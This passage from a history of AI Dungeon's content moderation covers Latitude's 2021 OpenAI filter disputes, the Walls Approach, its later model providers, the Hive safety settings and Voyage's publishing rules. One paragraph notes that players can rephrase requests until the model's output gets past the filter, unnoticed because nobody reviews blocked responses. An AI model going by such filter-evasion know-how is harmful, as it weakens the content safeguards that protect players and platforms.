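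In July Latitude changed the filter to prevent some common false positives, but conceded that it was still not "as context-sensitive or elegant as we want it to be".

### The August 2021 agreement

In mid-August Latitude announced a new agreement with OpenAI. Until then, an input that triggered OpenAI's filter stopped the story. Now Latitude would send that input to one of its own language models so the player could continue. In the announcement, which Techdirt quotes, Latitude promised fewer incorrect flags and an end to "broader filters that go beyond Latitude's content policies". It also warned that its own models would be slower. Latitude stopped human review of unpublished stories the same month.

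The plan required a model that OpenAI did not control. Latitude did not name it, but it was probably an early form of the new Griffin, the game's free model. Latitude's *What is Griffin?* describes Griffin as a version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models for anyone to download. GPT-3 had about 29 times as many parameters, so a player whose input triggered the filter could expect noticeably weaker writing.

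Latitude had switched the system on by 23 August and withdrew it on 25 August because it had moved far more players than intended. In explaining the mistake, Latitude said OpenAI required it to move players to Latitude's models if they triggered the filter "too many times", a rule missing from the passage Techdirt quotes. A subscriber paying for GPT-3 could therefore lose access to it because of false positives. Latitude promised to alert anyone it moved in future and to let them request a refund for the last month. Moving players was much milder than banning them and didn't require anyone to read their stories, but it still penalised players for the filter's mistakes.

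Techdirt's case study, one of a series on difficult moderation decisions, presents the August agreement as the resolution of the affair and leaves out the rollback and the larger change that followed in September. Its title rightly attributes the sexual content both to the game's users and to "Its Own AI". The study dates the start of the content problems to GPT-3, but Walton had acknowledged them in December 2019, when the game still ran on GPT-2. One of the questions it poses to other companies is how to apply moderation standards to content that stays private.

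### The Walls Approach

Latitude announced the Walls Approach on 30 September 2021. The walls are limits on what the model may generate. Players can do what they like inside them, and Latitude does not punish anyone for reaching one.

Latitude prohibits only one kind of content in unpublished stories. Its *What content is not allowed on AI Dungeon?* defines this as content that "promotes or glorifies" the sexual exploitation of children, while its *Community Guidelines* also prohibits content "suggesting" it. The difference could matter to a player like CabbieCat, the abuse survivor who used the game to work through the experience. A survivor's story need not promote or glorify abuse, but it could easily suggest it, and Latitude does not explain how its software would distinguish between the two. Even if the filter did block such a story, no stranger would read it.

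According to Latitude, the model writes several possible responses to each input, the filter checks them, and the player gets one that passes; if none does, the player sees a message explaining what happened and offering ways to continue. Until September 2021, a bug made the filter's message identical to the one for technical errors, so players could not tell whether the game had blocked their story or failed.

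Writing several responses should hide most false positives. If the filter wrongly blocked 5% of harmless responses, the model wrote three each turn, and the errors were independent, all three would be blocked only once in 8,000 turns. But the errors are not independent, because all three responses continue the same story. In a scene about a mother and her children, every response is likely to mention the children, so the family scenes that the first filter blocked would still be the most likely to be blocked.

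Because the Walls Approach limits the model, Latitude also doesn't have to decide who was to blame for a passage. The approach works the same way whether the player steered the story towards prohibited content or the model produced it unprompted. In 2021, Latitude had banned players for text that the model wrote. Under the Walls Approach, a player affected by a mistake loses a passage of text rather than an account.

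The policy does nothing to deter players from rephrasing a request until a response gets past the filter, and Latitude is unlikely to find out when they do, because nobody reviews blocked responses. Latitude accepted this weaker enforcement in exchange for privacy.

Human moderators still review published stories. Latitude had closed the Explore page, where players found one another's work, on 15 April 2021, saying it wanted to rebuild the page "safely". The closure came eleven days before Latitude switched on the filter, which gives some support to its later claim that its first concern was published stories. Players could publish again from 24 September. The Community Guidelines now ban several kinds of published content that the Walls Approach does not cover, including hate speech and the promotion of self-harm. They exempt private stories and unlisted stories made for personal use, so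 a player can give friends a link to an unlisted story without these rules applying to it.

### Latitude's apology

Latitude's fullest apology is the unsigned page about OpenAI and filters on the AI Dungeon help site. The company probably wrote it in the last months of 2022, more than a year after the events. The footer is dated 2023, but the text places the Walls Approach announcement "last year", which points to 2022. The text also describes the collection of model data as opt-in only, a change Latitude made after the intrusion of August 2022.

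In it, Latitude apologized for the rushed filter, the mistaken bans, the reading of private stories and the unsafe training data. It also spread the responsibility, mentioning its short deadline and saying it had parted ways with employees and consultants whose advice it now regretted. It did not name them, so players cannot tell who recommended human review or who approved it. But Latitude did not blame OpenAI for everything. It called itself "accountable for choosing our tech partners", and had by then chosen several new ones.

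### Did Latitude leave OpenAI?

Latitude stopped offering OpenAI's language models at the start of 2022 but was offering one again by June 2023. The description "left OpenAI" is accurate only for the period in between.

The main replacement was AI21 Labs, an Israeli company. On 25 October 2021 Latitude gave its highest-paying subscribers a test version of Dragon, the game's best model, running on AI21's Jurassic-1 Jumbo. In December it began offering OpenAI and AI21 versions of Dragon side by side. The OpenAI version had an extra filter, and when this blocked a story, the player got a message to change the prompt or switch to the AI21 version. On 31 December Latitude announced that it "won't be able to offer" the OpenAI version in the new year.

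That wording leaves open who ended the arrangement. AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022) presents the change as Latitude's choice, made because of OpenAI's restrictions on violence and the cost of running the game. AI21 was advertising its services, but both reasons are believable because Latitude had itself complained about the restrictions on violence, and its vice president of product, Ryan Seamons, told AI21 that AI was one of Latitude's largest continuing expenses. Jurassic-1 Jumbo had 178 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. Latitude later moved to a version with 17 billion, which was cheaper and faster, and made up some of the lost quality by generating several responses and picking the best.

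Latitude used up its AI21 quota within about a day of starting the test, and many players were frustrated with the new Dragon. In June 2023 AI21 retired the Jurassic-1 models, so Latitude had to move the remaining players to the models' successor. Latitude then halved the amount of text the successor could take in at once for top subscribers, citing a miscommunication with AI21. Latitude still depended on another company for its best model, but it had more alternatives than in 2021, including Wyvern, which it had built on a larger EleutherAI model.

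OpenAI's technology returned to the game through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which ran ChatGPT with its own content filters. Players triggered these filters unexpectedly, and in June 2023 Latitude was trying to adjust them. On 6 October, Latitude replaced AI21's Dragon with ChatGPT as the default model for new subscribers in the test version of the game. The change reached the main version on 11 October.

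After that Latitude kept adding models from different sources, as Latitude's *AI Versions and Updates* (2024) records.

| Date | Change in AI Dungeon's models |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Test of an AI21 model for Dragon |
| January 2022 | OpenAI's Dragon no longer available |
| February 2022 | Wyvern, built on an EleutherAI model, enters testing |
| June 2023 | ChatGPT in testing through Azure |
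| October 2023 | ChatGPT becomes the default for new subscribers |
| December 2023 | Mixtral and MythoMax, two models with downloadable weights, enter testing |
| February 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for the top subscription tiers; Tiefighter, another downloadable model, for everyone |

Latitude then replaced Griffin with MythoMax as the main free model. Latitude's *Making MythoMax the main free model in AI Dungeon* reports that six times as many players were using MythoMax or Tiefighter as Griffin. Latitude may not have run these models itself, since it mentions working with "providers" to fix faults in MythoMax and Mixtral. But any company with suitable hardware can host a downloadable model, so Latitude could switch hosts if one objected to the stories.

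Offering several models also let Latitude apply a provider's rules only to that provider's model. In the spring of 2021, OpenAI's demands had affected the whole game. In October 2023, the game did not allow players to use ChatGPT with the Mature setting, and Latitude fixed bugs that had let them do so. Subscribers who wanted a mature story could choose another model.

### The safety settings and Hive

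The Mature setting is one of three. Latitude roughly compares Safe to the American film rating PG, Moderate to PG-13 and Mature to R. Safe is the default, and players can change it. The settings replaced the old safe mode in Phoenix, the game's 2023 redesign, after players complained that safe mode still let through scenes that made them uncomfortable. Latitude admitted that it had not judged the safety of generated text well, and brought in the content-safety firm Hive to do it.

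Hive's software gives each passage from the model a safety score. If a passage does not meet the standard for the player's setting, the game supplies a different passage or tells the player there was a problem. Players can loosen this check by choosing another setting, but the ban on sexual content involving children applies at every setting. The settings are close to what Walton wanted in February 2021, when he spoke of letting players avoid unwanted content.

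Having an outside firm score the text seems to conflict with Latitude's promise that unpublished single-player content is "never moderated". Latitude says that Hive doesn't keep the text, read it or train its models on it. Latitude also defines moderation narrowly, as flags, suspensions and bans, and the promise is accurate by that definition. But moderation ordinarily includes blocking text, and software does block text in private stories, though without punishing anyone.

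The privacy risk is smaller than in 2021 but remains. Latitude describes sending Hive only the model's output, but that output can repeat names and details the player typed. Players also have to trust Hive to follow its terms. Latitude mentions no exemption for those who choose Mature. Players who opt in to a separate programme, "Improve the AI", may share more. Since March 2023 Latitude has told them that it may pass their inputs and the model's replies to current or potential AI providers.

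Published work has a separate system of ratings: Everyone, Teen, Mature and Unrated. Unrated allows explicit sex between consenting adults. Before a player publishes a scenario (a starting point for other players' stories), software suggests a rating, and the author can ask for a person to check it. Some rules depend on single words. Any mention of a succubus raises a scenario to at least Mature, and the abbreviation "NSFW" makes it Unrated. These rules could misjudge a harmless scenario, much as the 2021 filter misjudged a mention of a laptop, but the only consequence for the author would be a wrong label. The ratings do not limit what happens during play, which depends on each player's own safety setting.

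### Stricter publishing rules on Voyage

Latitude announced its second product, Voyage, on 21 April 2026 in *Voyage Launches the First AI-Native RPG Platform, Signaling the Future of Gaming*. Players build worlds for role-playing games by describing them. The announcement lists Google's AI Futures Fund among the investors but does not name the language models that Voyage uses, so it does not establish that they are Google's.

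Latitude's *Voyage Community Guidelines* have no Unrated category above Mature and forbid players to publish explicit sexual content, which AI Dungeon permits. Private worlds come under the Walls Approach, as private stories do in AI Dungeon. Latitude tells creators to rate a world by its overall tone rather than by any single concept, but also says that one mention of higher-rated content raises the whole world's rating. A creator could reasonably interpret these two rules in opposite ways.

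Latitude does not explain why Voyage is stricter, but one possible reason is commercial. In an interview with NFX in early 2026, Walton agreed that owners of well-known fictional worlds could work with Voyage and check the results against their own guidelines. These owners might not want their characters to appear beside explicit material. Voyage's rules would also make it easier to work with large publishers. In 2020, Walton had expected those publishers to avoid games like his.

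### Walton's later views

Walton appears to have said little in public about moderation since 2021, and the NFX interview is his fullest later statement. He recalled that people had wanted to copy social media companies by flagging what users did and banning those who broke the rules. With private stories, he said, this "felt like a huge invasion of people's privacy". He still favoured what is essentially the Walls Approach, with "some guardrails around the ai" but players otherwise free to test its boundaries without worrying that someone would read their stories.

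In 2021 Walton described the dispute as a tension between user freedom and community safety, but he later said that Latitude had been "caught between" OpenAI and its players. He also blamed his own inexperience, having gone from graduating to managing people within about a year.

Walton told NFX, one of his investors, that players were now "very happy" with how Latitude balanced safety and privacy. He gave no figures to support this, but the company did report fewer problems with the filter. He also believed that the industry as a whole had moved towards Latitude's position. That claim is too broad, because OpenAI still monitors API customers' text for abuse by default.

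He has said even less about open models or the risks of relying on a provider. In the NFX interview he treated the model as a replaceable part, recalling that moving from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had essentially meant changing "a string", a short piece of text in the code. But players could tell models apart, and many complained when Latitude replaced OpenAI's Dragon with AI21's. Latitude released a new test version in January 2022 after a couple of weeks of repairs.
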